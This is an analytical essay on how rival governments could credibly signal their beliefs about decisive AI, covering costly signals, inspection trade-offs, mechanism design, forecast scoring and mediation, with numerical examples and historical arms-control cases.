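### Four kinds of cost

Fearon (1997) distinguished two ways a state can use costs to gain credibility. It can sink costs, by spending something it will never get back, or tie its hands, by arranging to incur a cost later if it breaks its word. *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek 2020) adds two more. The four mechanisms differ in whether the cost falls now or later, and whether it is fixed or depends on what the state does next. The AI examples in the table are illustrations.

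| | The state pays whatever it does later | The amount depends on what the state does later |
|---|---|---|
| **Paid now** | Sunk cost: funding a joint research centre | Reducible cost: leaving a deposit that the state recovers if it complies |
| **Paid later** | Instalment cost: running that centre every year | Tied hands: a public promise that would be embarrassing to break |

Patell and Guest argue that sunk costs are a poor way for a state to show it would not abuse a decisive advantage, because an aggressive state gains more than a restrained one from being left alone. The same problem affects claims about AI's importance. Suppose a government wastes money to show that it thinks AI is ordinary, and its rival responds by relaxing its checks from a 93% chance of detection to 33%. A government that really puts the chance of a decisive outcome at 1% gains a payoff of 20 from being believed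 and has no reason to cheat. One that puts the chance at 50% gains the same 20, plus about 65 from cheating, which the weaker checks have made worthwhile. It would pay up to 85 to be believed, while the honest government would pay only up to 20, so it can match any amount the honest government is willing to waste. Instalment costs have the same weakness, since the state pays them whether or not it cheats.

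Tying hands looks better because an honest government expects no penalty, but the penalty for cheating has to be huge. With a 33% chance of detection, a government that sees a 50% chance of a decisive outcome would need to face an extra loss of about 197 units, on top of the original 8, for cheating to stop being worthwhile. Patell and Guest doubt that American voters would punish a leader for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary if the United States seemed to benefit. They also worry more broadly that a loss that looks large today may be trivial to a state that AI has made far stronger, which they call the power shift problem.

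They find reducible costs more promising. In one version, the United States would house a large number of AI chips in a country it has little control over and keep using them remotely. If it broke its commitment, the host could seize or destroy them. On the payoffs above, the chips would have to be worth about 197 units to deter cheating with a 33% chance of detection, but only 93 with a 50% chance, so a deposit can partly make up for weak monitoring. An honest government would lose nothing unless somebody falsely accused it. If it saw a 10% chance of losing a deposit of 197 that way, its expected loss would be about 20, as much as it hoped to gain by being believed. However, if the state gets the chips back on a fixed date, it can wait until then to cheat. A sufficiently powerful state might also take them back by force, if it acted before the host destroyed them.

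Leaders and their aims also change, which Patell and Guest call the type shift problem. *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?*, a May 2026 article in the newsletter Geopolitechs, reports that Chinese analysts already raise a version of this problem about the United States. They worry that Congress or a later administration could undo an agreement and use China's own concessions as evidence that China was not complying. Beliefs about AI can also change quickly, so a state that honestly opened its data centres might soon want to close them.

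An imperfect signal can still be useful if a small change in the listener's estimate would change its decision. In the earlier example of preventive attack, a government that would lose 20 units by attacking, and 200 if a rival's secret project succeeded, attacks when it is more than 10% sure that the project exists. Suppose the government is 12% sure, and the rival then does something that a state with a secret project is half as likely to do as a state without one. The government's estimate falls to about 6%, and it doesn't attack. Patell and Guest similarly argue that foreign governments that are unsure whether a decisive advantage is possible need much less reassurance than ones that are certain the United States is about to get one.

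### Proving that one is afraid

A government that says AI is decisive and frightening cannot prove that it believes this by spending heavily or locking down its laboratories. Both are expensive, but a government that wanted to win the race would do the same.

Accepting inspection is better evidence. In a hypothetical deal, two countries open their sites to each other, and each loses 15 units because the other learns some of its secrets. In return, the chance that the other breaks out undetected falls by 30 percentage points. The victim of a decisive breakout would lose 200 units. The table compares three governments that all claim to be frightened. The first sincerely thinks AI has a 50% chance of being decisive, and is too far behind to expect much from a secret project of its own. The second also believes this but plans to break out itself. The third privately puts the chance at 1%.

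| Government | Protection gained | Secrets lost | Covert option lost | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frightened and far behind | 30 | 15 | 7 | +8 |
| Planning to break out | 30 | 15 | 101 | −86 |
| Exaggerating | 1 | 15 | 4 | −18 |

Only the frightened government accepts. But if being believed brings each government another 20 units, for example through technology offered in exchange for restraint, the exaggerating government also gains slightly by accepting. A rival can then be fairly sure that a government that accepts isn't racing, but not that it is afraid.

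Slowing one's own programme has the same limitation. A government gives up a lot by slowing down if it hopes to gain a decisive advantage from AI, but fairly little if it thinks no such advantage exists. If the leading country slows down, it may fear losing control of AI or may think that a lead is worth little. Its rival doesn't necessarily need to know which, because in either case the leading country has less to gain from cheating than if it expected to control a decisive technology.

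A state can also show fear by risking something it wants. In *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining*, Yoder (2026) compares reassurance, in which a state tries to show that its goals are compatible with another's, with bargaining, in which it tries to show that it cares enough to fight. He concludes that reassurance is usually harder. A determined state loses nothing by publicly committing to stand firm, because it never intended to back down, while a bluffing state that does so takes a real risk. States that want to reassure others usually have to weaken themselves, by cutting forces or depending more on a rival, and even a peaceful state may not want to do that when it has other enemies.

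A government's claim to fear AI works somewhat like a threat in Yoder's account. The government could tell its legislature that it will reject any treaty with less than a 93% chance of detecting cheating. It loses nothing by saying this if it really would reject such a treaty, but if it is exaggerating and wants a deal, it may lose the deal. A government that says it is terrified but refuses to commit itself therefore looks insincere. The test doesn't work on a government that wants the talks to collapse.

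Calling AI ordinary is closer to reassurance, and Yoder gives a further reason to distrust it. A state whose power is growing has a strong motive to cooperate while others can still stop it, whatever it plans to do later. A government that expects its laboratories to automate AI research within a year might accept substantial inspection in the meantime, then withdraw once it no longer fears how other states would respond.

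In principle, overstatement is harder to expose than understatement, because a government that thinks AI is ordinary can give up a secret programme without much regret, while one that secretly thinks AI is decisive has to give up something it values highly to pass for a sceptic. The best test for exaggeration is therefore whether a government will make a sacrifice unrelated to AI, such as a trade concession in return for more inspectors. In practice, understatement may be harder to expose for now, because a government that understates its belief can make generous offers and still keep the option of a secret programme in hidden clusters.

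### What AI measures would reveal

*Decoding Intentions* (2023), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, was an early attempt to apply costly signals to AI. It warns that these signals involve trade-offs between transparency, privacy and security, and can confuse some observers. It also notes that companies lead much of AI innovation and may have different motives from their governments.

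It is difficult to infer a government's belief from a company's sacrifice. As of May 2026, according to Geopolitechs, Anthropic was limiting access to Mythos, a model that was very good at finding and exploiting software flaws, to its own researchers and selected partners. Withholding a product costs money, so this was some evidence that the company thought the model was dangerous. It was much weaker evidence of what the US government thought, and a suspicious foreign official could have concluded that the Americans were keeping a weapon to themselves.

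A unilateral pause would be more informative if a government imposed it. A country seven months ahead that stopped for three months while its rival kept going would give up nearly half its lead. The longer the pause lasted, the more of its lead the country would lose and the more its rival would learn, but the government could end the pause at any time. The rival would also need a way to check whether the pause covered undeclared laboratories. A refusal to pause wouldn't necessarily mean that a country was racing for a decisive lead. Yoder's point about other enemies applies here too, because countries outside the negotiation would also catch up during a pause.

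According to Geopolitechs, some Chinese experts already use domestic regulation to test American sincerity, arguing that a country truly worried about frontier AI would strengthen its own rules before lecturing others. American experts reply that California has a frontier AI law and that federal consumer-protection and cybersecurity rules also apply. Many AI rules have little to do with takeoff, but a requirement to review the most powerful models before release is stronger evidence of concern. A government hoping for a decisive lead would be reluctant to impose one because, as Geopolitechs points out, it would slow American companies and help Chinese ones catch up.

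A rival could discount even an American review requirement. The article predicts that Washington would slow its own companies and then press Beijing to slow Chinese ones. Some Chinese observers think the United States seeks limits on others when its technological lead is small and relies on pressure when the lead is large. They would see the requirement as the first step in an effort to restrain China. The United States could make that reading less plausible by keeping the requirement for some time without asking for anything in return, which would also be a greater sacrifice.

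A measure meant to show peaceful intentions can also reveal an alarming belief. Patell and Guest suggest that the US Defense Department could stop giving AI-derived weapons a special status that lets it report secret programmes to only a few members of Congress. It could also promise to use such weapons only in response to aggression. They acknowledge that these steps might convince adversaries that new AI weapons are on the way. A government that has been calling AI an ordinary commercial technology would have trouble explaining why it needed the promise.

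Opening data centres to inspectors is the measure most closely tied to the covert option, but a government that later shuts them out cannot take back the secrets they have already seen. Releasing internal assessments also gives away secrets permanently, and a further problem is that the government chooses what to release.

### When silence looks like guilt

If a government can prove what it believes without giving anything up, others can learn something from its silence. In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each showed that sellers who can prove the quality of their goods may end up fully disclosing it, because buyers assume the worst about any seller who keeps quiet. This process is called unravelling.

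Suppose an official assessment gives a 1%, 10%, 30% or 50% chance of a decisive outcome, and the rival thinks each equally likely. The rival will demand lighter checks if it believes the figure is lower. If nobody publishes, the rival assumes the average, about 23%, so governments with assessments of 1% and 10% do better by publishing them. Once they do, the rival infers that a silent government is at 30% or 50%, an average of 40%, so a government at 30% publishes too. Only a government at 50% would then stay silent, so the rival can infer its figure.

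Real assessments don't fit this example well. A government can commission a reassuring report for publication and keep an alarming one secret, and rivals can't verify that no such report exists. It may not have a single assessment, because its agencies disagree. The chain of reasoning also requires everyone to agree on which results are bad news, but a low figure that reassures a rival may lose the government its funding at home. A government may also keep quiet to protect its sources or a laboratory's methods. If publishing would do 15 units of harm to a government at 10%, and lighter checks would gain it only 12, it stays silent, and a rival who assumes the worst from its silence is wrong.

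The inspections of Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War show how serious that mistake can be. Iraq had suspended its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes by 1996, though it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. According to Coe and Vaynman, it obstructed inspectors because it feared for Saddam Hussein's life. The United States was supporting efforts to overthrow him, and the CIA had placed agents in inspection teams. His palaces were large enough to hide weapons work, but he also lived in them. The office that hid the weapons programmes also ran Saddam's personal security, so inspectors who questioned its staff about weapons could have learned how he protected himself. Nearly all the visits that Iraq obstructed involved places like these.

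Senior American officials concluded from Iraq's secrecy that it must have weapons to hide, although some intelligence analysts pointed to the regime's security as another motive. This sort of unravelling inference had some basis, since Iraq had hidden weapons programmes before. But the officials assumed that an Iraq with no weapons to hide would have lost very little by being open.

*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) describes a disclosure that worked better. In 1967 West German officials worried that the Soviet Union would use nuclear inspections to steal industrial technology. But they also recognised that inspections would let Moscow see that West Germany wasn't building a bomb, which reduced the Soviet incentive to attack. The inspectors would learn a lot about nuclear plants and very little about the country's armed forces. West Germany could therefore prove its innocence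 safely, which Saddam thought he could not do.

### How much inspection a state can afford

Coe and Vaynman offer this trade-off as a general explanation of why arms control is rare. In their model, one state may arm in secret and another tries to stop it. The first state can accept monitoring or stay closed, leaving the second to rely on its own intelligence. Monitoring makes cheating easier to detect, but may also improve the second state's prospects in a war or an arms race. A deal is possible only if some level of monitoring is enough to deter cheating but not so much that the second state would rather exploit what it has learned than keep the agreement.

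If a rival thinks a country believes AI will be decisive, it needs monitoring with a higher minimum detection rate, while secrets kept near AI systems lower the maximum rate the country can safely accept. Suppose that maximum is 60%. A rival that thinks the country puts the chance of a decisive outcome at 1% needs a rate of only 33%, so the two can agree. If the rival thinks the country puts the chance at 50%, it needs 93%, which is more than the country can accept. A government that overstates its belief for some small advantage could therefore make an otherwise workable agreement impossible.

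Coe and Vaynman find that if monitoring revealed only whether a state was cheating, a deal would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat. With good enough monitoring, a violator would gain no more of a head start than it would have had without an agreement, and both sides would avoid the cost of competing in the meantime. For AI, this suggests that a high estimate of decisiveness does not by itself rule out an agreement, but the result depends on monitoring that can detect cheating with near certainty.

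The evidence comes from arms races that account for almost 40% of the world's arming in the past two centuries. Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships without any inspections, because spies and journalists could see a battleship under construction. Limits on armies and air forces would have needed inspectors, and the powers never agreed on any. Britain resisted inspection partly because its war supplies had run dangerously low. The head of its navy called this the "bareness of the cupboard", and another official feared France would realise that Britain's promise to defend it was worthless.

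Vaynman and Volpe examine how the trade-off depends on how easily an observer can distinguish a technology's military uses from its civilian ones, and on how widely each sector uses it. Inspectors have to look more closely when the uses are hard to tell apart, and they learn more about things unrelated to the agreement when the technology is widely used. Across 24 weapons technologies, Vaynman and Volpe find a "dead zone" where both problems occur and agreements almost always fail. It includes drones, cyber weapons and, since about 1970, weapons in space. The only agreement they found there was the Biological Weapons Convention, which is hard to verify.

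In talks on banning anti-satellite weapons that began in 1978, Soviet negotiators often asked the United States to include the Space Shuttle, because a spacecraft that can meet a satellite to repair it can also sabotage it. The Americans said they would never use the shuttle that way, but struggled to find a way to prove it. They considered inspections too great a risk to their military secrets. The talks failed, and so did two later rounds.

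Vaynman and Volpe put AI in the dead zone and expect efforts to control it to face insurmountable problems. They suggest regulating what states do with such technologies instead of what they possess, but admit that others could then respond only after the damage was done. Such regulation would be little help against a decisive advantage. Their pessimism is most convincing for limits on military uses of AI, where an inspector would have to work out what a piece of software was for. A limit on the size of training runs avoids that problem because it applies whatever the software is for. Daley therefore places large training clusters somewhere between missile silos, which are easy to see and tell apart, and biotechnology, which is neither.

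The limit still leaves the inspected country exposed. Daley explains that a monitor checking the size of a training run could learn how fast the country can mobilise its computing power, where the bottlenecks are, which sites support national security work and how a leading laboratory organises its training. The country also has to consider what a future AI system might deduce from the stored data. According to Geopolitechs, some Chinese experts fear that even joint safety tests could be used to gather intelligence on Chinese companies. They would probably reject "white-box" inspection, in which outsiders see a model's internal workings, but promises about a model are hard to verify if nobody can look inside it.

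Coe and Vaynman suggest using a third party, trusted by both sides, that reports only whether a state is complying. Daley wants monitoring systems that separate the evidence of compliance from everything else and let the inspected state check what they collected. He cites early work that reduced leaks of other information in six limited verification tasks, but says no one knows whether the methods would hold up against a hostile government. If inspection exposed no legitimate secrets, a government that refused it would have one less innocent explanation, so offers and refusals of inspection would be easier to interpret.

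### How people respond to costly signals

Quek tested experimentally how the four kinds of cost affect credibility. For sunk costs, instalment costs and tied hands, a low-cost signal was no more credible than a free one, but a high-cost signal was much more credible. For reducible costs, even a small cost increased credibility, and a larger one increased it more. Quek's theory is mainly about threats, so the pattern may not hold for reassurance. If it does, a government probably gains no credibility by publishing one harmless safety report, but might gain some by depositing a modest number of chips.

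Experiments on broken promises of peace have produced conflicting results. Yoder cites studies in which the public punished leaders less for breaking assurances than for abandoning threats, or didn't punish them at all. Patell and Guest cite a 2025 survey experiment by Takei, who concluded that the prospect of public punishment can make assurances credible. Neither result is strong evidence of what voters would do if breaking a promise seemed to offer their country lasting dominance.

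Observers may also disagree about the same signal. In *The Price of Peace*, Kertzer, Rathbun and Rathbun (2019) ran two survey experiments on the American public about the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran. Costly signals most changed the minds of people who had needed the least reassurance, which pushed opinions further apart. Officials with access to intelligence may judge signals differently from survey respondents. But a treaty usually needs support from some of the most suspicious people in a legislature, and these experiments give reason to think they would be the hardest to persuade.

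Measures that remove a state's ability to cheat are better than measures that only demonstrate its sincerity. Even if a hawk learns nothing from a rival's offer to open its data centres, he is still safer if inspectors can find a prohibited training run there. A public promise or a voluntary pause does not protect him in this way, because it reassures only people who are willing to treat it as evidence of sincerity.

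## Can the rules of the negotiation make it pay to tell the truth?

With costly signals, each government has to prove its own sincerity. Negotiators can also try to write incentive-compatible rules, under which a government does best by reporting its true belief. The same principle applies in a sealed-bid auction where the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid. Each bidder's bid affects whether she wins but not what she pays, so she has no reason to bid anything other than what the object is worth to her. Economists call the study of such rules mechanism design.

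### What no procedure can guarantee

Fey and Ramsay, in *Uncertainty and Incentives in Crisis Bargaining*, ask whether any procedure could guarantee that two states with private information will settle a dispute without war. States can bargain through summits, mediators, ultimatums or years of diplomatic notes, so nobody could check every possible procedure. Fey and Ramsay therefore use the revelation principle, which the economist Roger Myerson proved in 1979. According to this principle, if a procedure leads to some outcome when each state plays it as well as it can, a much simpler procedure would lead to the same outcome. In the simpler procedure, each state reports what it privately knows, a fixed rule turns the reports into an outcome, and neither state can gain by lying if the other is honest.

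In one example, country 1 can challenge country 2, which then gives in or resists. If it resists, country 1 backs down or fights. Each country knows whether war would harm it a little or a lot, but doesn't know this about the other. In one equilibrium, country 1 always challenges, country 2 resists only if war would harm it a little, and country 1 then fights only if war would harm it a little. In the simple version, both countries report "a little" or "a lot", and the reports determine the outcome. War follows if both say "a little". If only country 2 says it, country 1 backs down, and if country 2 says "a lot", it gives in. A country that war would harm a lot doesn't gain by saying "a little", because it might then have to fight. If no simple procedure with honest reports can guarantee peace, no complicated procedure can either.

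When states are unsure only of each other's costs of war, an arbitrator can keep the peace by offering each side a share of the prize equal to its known chance of winning, which both prefer to fighting. But Fey and Ramsay prove that any procedure that always avoids war must give a state the same deal on average, whatever its private costs. Otherwise a state with high costs would say whatever a state with low costs would say to get a better deal. A state can benefit from having lower costs only if there is some risk of war.

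Guaranteeing peace is harder when states are unsure of each other's strength. Suppose that each of two states is equally likely to be strong or weak, that a strong state beats a weak one 80% of the time, and that evenly matched states each win half the time. A strong state then expects to win 65% of the time. If war does each side damage worth 10% of the prize, a strong state will refuse any share below 55%. Because a weak state can imitate a strong one, a procedure that always avoids war would have to give each side at least 55%, whatever its strength, and those shares add up to more than the whole prize. An outside power could close the gap by adding another 10% of the prize. An even split would also satisfy both sides if war did each of them damage worth 15%.

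*Mechanism design goes to war* (Fey and Ramsay, 2008) considers two states whose information is correlated, so a state that expects a lot from war can infer that its rival expects little. Fey and Ramsay find that no procedure can guarantee peace in their example, even one that can punish states by destroying part of the prize.

These proofs assume that either state can fight at any stage, including after it sees the proposed settlement. They also assume that both states began with the same beliefs about the odds, which may not be true of two governments arguing about AI. And they show only that no procedure can guarantee peace, so a procedure might still make war unlikely.

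To apply them to verification, we can treat a collapse of the talks and an unrestrained race as the war. A government's fear of AI then resembles a private cost, because it affects what that government would suffer. Its laboratories' discoveries about future AI are more like private strength, because they affect what a race would mean for both sides.

In Fey and Ramsay's models, private information affects what a state gets from war but not how much it values a settlement, so a given share of territory is worth the same to a strong state as to a weak one. But in verification negotiations, a frightened government values an extra inspector in its rival's data centres more than a relaxed one does. This gives negotiators more hope, because they can use the difference to get governments to reveal what they believe.

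### Accepting the checks one demands

Reciprocal inspection is the simplest such rule, and a small model shows its effect. Let *s* be the strictness of inspection, from 0 to 1. Inspecting the rival raises a government's payoff by *Es*, where *E* is larger the more it fears a secret breakout. Being inspected lowers its payoff by *Cs*²/2, where *C* is larger the more inspection harms it. This harm grows faster than *s* because the first checks reveal little and the last ones reach its most sensitive sites. If only the rival has to submit, the government asks for a strictness of 1, however small its fear. If both have to submit, its best choice is *E*/*C*, or 1 if *E* is larger than *C*.

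A government with an *E* of 40 and a *C* of 80 therefore asks for a strictness of 0.5, which leaves it 10 units better off than with no inspection. Asking for the maximum would gain it nothing, because the loss of its secrets would cancel out the protection. The United States faced a similar trade-off when it realised that its "anytime, anywhere" demand would bring Soviet inspectors into its own factories.

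A government with little to hide has no such reason to hold back. If its *E* is only 10 but its *C* is also 10, it asks for the maximum, although it is much less afraid than the first government. It will also want to justify the demand, most obviously by claiming that AI is decisive. A strict request therefore shows only that a government's fear is large compared with what inspectors could take from it.

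Planning to cheat raises *C*, so a request for strict checks is some evidence that a government has no such plan. But *C* includes only what inspectors would find, so a government with a well-hidden project can make the same request and lose little.

The rule for combining two requests also matters. Suppose one government wants a strictness of 0.5, the other wants 0.3, and the treaty averages their requests. The first will ask for more than it wants and the second for less, until they are asking for 1 and 0. If the treaty adopts the looser of the two requests, both can be honest. The government that wants 0.5 gets it whenever its rival asks for more, and if its rival asks for 0.3, exaggerating changes nothing. This works as long as each government is worse off the further the standard is from the level it wants.

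The looser-request rule also suits sovereign states, since neither has to accept stricter checks than it asked for. But honest requests may produce a standard too weak to deter anyone. A government that means to cheat will honestly prefer very light checks, and under this rule the agreed standard can be no stricter than what it requests.

### Choosing from a menu

Negotiators could also offer a government several packages that combine stricter or lighter inspection with different compensation. Its choice would then reveal something about its belief about takeoff. In the example below, a government would lose 200 units if its rival achieved a decisive breakout, as before. Strict inspection of the rival cuts the chance of an undetected breakout from 40% to 10%, but the government has to give the rival something worth 15 units, such as technology or a trade concession, to compensate for the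 secrets the rival loses.

| Package | Chance of an undetected breakout | Payment to the rival | Total cost to a government that puts the chance of a decisive outcome at 50% | Total cost to one that puts it at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 10% | 15 | 10 + 15 = 25 | 2 + 15 = 17 |
| Light | 40% | 0 | 40 | 8 |

The more frightened government prefers the strict package, which costs it 25 instead of 40, and the calmer one prefers the light package, which costs it 8 instead of 17, so neither gains by misrepresenting its beliefs. Any payment between 6 and 30 would lead them to choose different packages. With a payment of 15, a government's choice shows whether it puts the chance of a decisive outcome above or below 25%. Offering more packages would narrow the estimate further.

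The same method fails when the inspections are of the government's own sites. With the earlier payoffs, a secret project is worth about 4 units to a government that gives a decisive outcome a 1% chance, and 101 to one that gives it a 50% chance. Negotiators want the second government under strict inspection. If strict inspection would end the project and light inspection would not, the payment for accepting strict inspection must be at least 101 units higher for the second government to choose it. But a difference of more than about 4 units would also attract the first government, so no payment can attract only the second.

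If accepting strict inspection came with a payment of 20 units, the government with little interest in cheating would choose strict inspection and the tempted one would choose light, so the wrong government would be inspected strictly. These choices would show negotiators whom to watch, but they couldn't act on this information. If the tempted government expected to face strict inspection even after choosing light, it would take the strict package and the 20 units, or leave the talks.

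Letting governments choose from a menu of inspection terms can reveal how exposed each one feels, but it can't get the government most tempted to attempt a breakout to volunteer for the closest inspection. When inspection is reciprocal, a government's choice reflects both how exposed it feels and how tempted it is. A government that hoped for its own breakout would therefore choose light inspection, as would one that thought AI was an ordinary technology.

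In practice, the menu might include what Daley calls a reciprocal warning bargain, in which both sides declare their largest training runs and accept monitoring but neither has to stop. If a government refused even this, its rival would have some reason to think that the government hoped for a lasting lead, although the government might only be protecting its laboratories' secrets.

### Scoring forecasts

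A more direct method is to ask each government for a probability and charge it for being wrong. In 1950 the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed scoring weather forecasts by the square of their error. Suppose a government reports a probability *r* that some event will happen, and let *x* be 1 if it happens and 0 if it doesn't. The government pays *k*(*r* − *x*)², where *k* is the stake. If it really believes the probability is *p*, its expected payment is

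*k*(*r* − *p*)² + *kp*(1 − *p*)

The second part doesn't depend on the report, and the first is smallest when *r* equals *p*, so a government with no other motive tells the truth.

A government that wants closer inspection of its rival does have another motive. Suppose each unit of overstatement brings it an outside benefit *β*. It then chooses the report that makes *β*(*r* − *p*) − *k*(*r* − *p*)² as large as possible, which is

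*r* = *p* + *β*/(2*k*)

With a *β* of 10 and a *k* of 20, the report is 0.25 too high, so a government that believes the probability is 30% reports 55%. Cutting the exaggeration to 0.01 takes a *k* of 500. If the government wants to understate, *β* is negative and the report is too low by the same amount.

High stakes also hurt honest governments. With a *k* of 500, a government that truthfully reports 30% pays 245 units if the event happens and 45 if it doesn't, or 105 on average. The organisers could give every government 105 units for taking part, but each would still be gambling a large sum on an event it might not be able to influence. The organisers might prefer to accept some exaggeration and correct for it. A rival that knew *β* and *k* could roughly recover the true belief by subtracting 25 percentage points from the report, except that every government with a belief above 75% would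 report 100%. But, as with cheap talk, the rival will rarely know the size or direction of the bias.

The most important forecast, whether AI will give one state a decisive advantage, can't be scored. If it does, nobody can make that state pay a fine, and the money would hardly matter to the losers. If it doesn't, there may be no date on which both sides accept that it never will. At best, the organisers could collect fines only if AI turned out not to be decisive. They would then be fining governments only for having put the probability too high, so a government with no other motive would report zero whatever it believed.

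Negotiators can instead score forecasts of earlier events, such as whether an AI system will halve the time needed for a set research task before a certain date. Finke examines measurable conditions for relaxing an AI agreement, some of which show how hard it is to choose such an indicator. Incidents of harm from AI are fairly easy to count, and one database recorded 370 in 2025. But 211 of these involved malicious actors, and a party with an interest in the total could cause more incidents. Finke also describes a test of whether people could make a model produce harmful output. No tester succeeded on all ten test cases in about 3,000 hours, but when the challenge was opened to anyone, several people did so within five days. Governments forecasting the result of such a test would first need to agree on who would be allowed to try.

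He notes a general tradeoff between how clearly an indicator can be checked and how accurately it measures the danger. The same tradeoff applies to decisiveness. A test of research speed may give a clear result, but that result is weak evidence of whether the faster country could disarm the slower one.

A government could still lie about the forecasts that aren't scored. Suppose it thinks there is a 40% chance that AI will automate AI research by 2028, and a 5% chance that the leader would then gain a decisive advantage. Ignoring other routes, it puts the overall chance of a decisive advantage at 2%. If only the first forecast is scored, it can report 40% honestly, replace the 5% with 90%, and claim an overall chance of 36%. Scoring would still expose a government that lied about the speed of progress, and would make it harder to deny expecting a fast takeoff while secretly preparing for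 one.

### Comparing the two governments' reports

Both governments observe much of the same science, so negotiators could check one's reports against the other's. In 1988 the economists Jacques Crémer and Richard McLean showed how an auctioneer could use correlations between bidders' private information to give bidders a reason to report honestly. Peer prediction, a related method, scores people on how well their reports match or predict other people's, which is useful when nobody can observe the truth directly.

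Suppose each government runs its own study of whether AI progress is about to speed up. Both start out thinking a speed-up is as likely as not, and each study gives the right answer 80% of the time. If one study indicates a speed-up, there is a 68% chance that the other does too. If the other government reports honestly, an honest government can expect the two reports to differ 32% of the time, and a lying one 68% of the time. If the lie is worth 10 units, a fine of 28 each time the reports differ is just enough to deter it. Two honest governments would still pay about 9 units each on average, so they would want compensation for taking part.

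Governments could also avoid the fines by agreeing to always report "no speed-up". Even rivals have a shared reason to call AI ordinary if both want to keep inspectors out. They wouldn't need to discuss it if each could guess what the other would say.

The method also depends on what the governments believed beforehand. If both initially put the chance of a speed-up at 10%, a government whose study indicated one would still think the other's study probably didn't. It would face a 62% chance of a fine if it reported honestly, but only 38% if it lied. The organisers could fix this by rewarding agreement on a surprising answer more than agreement on an expected one, but to set the rewards they need to know how surprising each government would find the answer. If one started at 50% and the other at 1%, and neither would reveal its estimate, the organisers couldn't tell which rewards would make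 honesty the better choice. Honest governments might also pay repeated fines because they interpreted the same evidence differently.

The last difficulty is that states may refuse to pay penalties. Fey and Ramsay give an example in their work on correlated information. Each state knows what share of a prize a war would be worth to it, and because war is wasteful, the two shares always add up to less than 100%. The states report their shares, and if the reports add up to less than 100%, each state gets what it claimed. If they add up to 100% or more, at least one state has lied, and each gets its claim minus the value of the whole prize.

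Suppose a war is worth 40% to one state, but it claims 60%. Its rival's share is equally likely to be anything from 0% to 60%. If the rival is honest, the lie goes unnoticed two thirds of the time and the state gets 60%. The rest of the time it ends up with minus 40%. Lying therefore gets it about 27% on average, less than the 40% it would get by telling the truth. This procedure always avoids war if states have to accept the result once they agree to take part.

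If the states can walk out, the penalty doesn't work. A state that faced a result of minus 40% would go to war instead and get 40%, so lying would earn it about 53% on average, more than honesty would. A treaty could take fines from property the states had already handed over, such as chips held in a third country, but a fine can't be larger than what the third country can keep.

### When a go-between helps

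A government may be more willing to confide in a mediator than in its rival. Whether this helps depends on what kind of information the government has and what the mediator already knows.

Fey and Ramsay (2010), in *When Is Shuttle Diplomacy Worth the Commute?*, study mediators who know only what the two sides tell them. They prove that when the private information is about resolve or the costs of war, such a mediator can't achieve anything the two sides couldn't achieve by talking directly. If the mediator would pass on an admission of weakness in a way that affected the bargaining, a state has the same reason to lie to the mediator as to its rival. If the mediator wouldn't, the state can safely admit weakness, but the admission doesn't affect the bargaining. The two sides don't need a mediator to make random choices either. Each can name a random number between 0 and 1, and they can add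 the two and keep only the part after the decimal point, which gives a result that neither side controls.

They also reanalysed data on past disputes between states, and found that mediators who only carried information had no significant effect on whether a dispute ended. They contrast this with the 1990 mission of Robert Gates, an American envoy who brought US intelligence and war-game results to India and Pakistan to show both governments that neither would benefit from a war. *Third-party knowledge and success in civil war mediation* (2020) similarly argues that mediators in civil wars are less easily misled when they already know the country and the fighters.

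A mediator's information is useful only if the parties believe it. Kydd (2003), in *Which Side Are You On?*, argues that a mediator who only wants peace is hard to believe, because such a mediator would tell each side that the other was ready to fight whether or not this was true. A mediator who favours one side can more credibly advise that side to make concessions. In 1982 the American secretary of state, Alexander Haig, who sympathised with Britain, truthfully warned Argentina that Britain would fight for the Falkland Islands, but Argentina's leader didn't believe him. In 1999 the Russian envoy Viktor Chernomyrdin, whose government was friendlier to Serbia, persuaded the Serbian leader to accept NATO's terms. Kydd attributes this to Russia's credible warning of a NATO ground invasion, though he notes that others doubt the threat was important.

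If Kydd is right, Beijing would have more reason to believe that Washington would reject light inspection if it heard this from a government that usually sides with China than from an official who only wanted to get a treaty signed.

*Mediation and Peace* (Hörner, Morelli and Squintani, 2015) finds that a mediator with no information of its own can help when states are unsure of each other's strength. In the paper's model, a weak state is reluctant to admit its weakness because a strong rival would demand more. A mediator can hear the admission in private and still sometimes propose an even split, which the strong state accepts because it can't tell whether its rival is weak. Weak states therefore lose less by being honest, and in the model the best mediator prevents war as effectively as an arbitrator who can enforce decisions.

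Suppose that war destroys 20% of the prize, that a strong state beats a weak one 85% of the time, and that each state has a 60% chance of being strong. Hörner and colleagues' formulas give a 28% risk of war when the states honestly tell each other their strength, and a 14% risk with the best mediator. But when both sides claim to be strong, the mediator has to walk out 38% of the time, knowing that war will follow. If the mediator never walked out, weak states would claim to be strong too. A diplomat who has spent months trying to save the talks may find it hard to walk out, and Hörner and colleagues acknowledge that mediation may be no better than direct talk if the mediator can't commit to doing so.

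The two results are consistent because they involve different kinds of private information. Fey and Ramsay's result suggests that a mediator with no other source of information won't help if a government is hiding only how much it fears AI, but a confidential mediator might help if the government is hiding what its laboratories have achieved. The mediator could use each side's results to propose terms without revealing which laboratory was ahead. Both governments would have to trust the mediator with secrets that the other side's intelligence services would want to steal.

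A government may also be unsure what an agreement would be worth to it. *Shuttle Diplomacy* (Gottardi and Mezzetti, 2024) models a mediator who meets the parties separately and helps each gradually work this out while proposing terms. In this model, repeated private meetings always make an efficient settlement possible, while a single-stage procedure does not. That could matter for AI, because a government may not have decided how much it would give up for better warning until it is asked to choose.

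### Testing the instruments together

Governments can also do technical work together before they agree on what AI is worth. Daley points to the Group of Scientific Experts, which spent two decades developing and testing methods for detecting nuclear explosions. The verification system of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty later included many of the group's ideas. The experts could find out whether seismic stations could detect a secret test without knowing how much the test would be worth to a government.

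Daley wants a faster version for AI, with short rounds of testing whose results the participants can revise. It could begin with each country running the same exercise separately, or with unofficial groups. Participants, including government agencies, AI laboratories, chip makers, cloud companies and independent scientists, would test what a monitoring system can detect, how quickly it gives warning and what secrets it leaks. He considers leaks as important as detection because a country that fears spying will restrict access, which makes its rival more doubtful of its compliance and likely to demand even more access.

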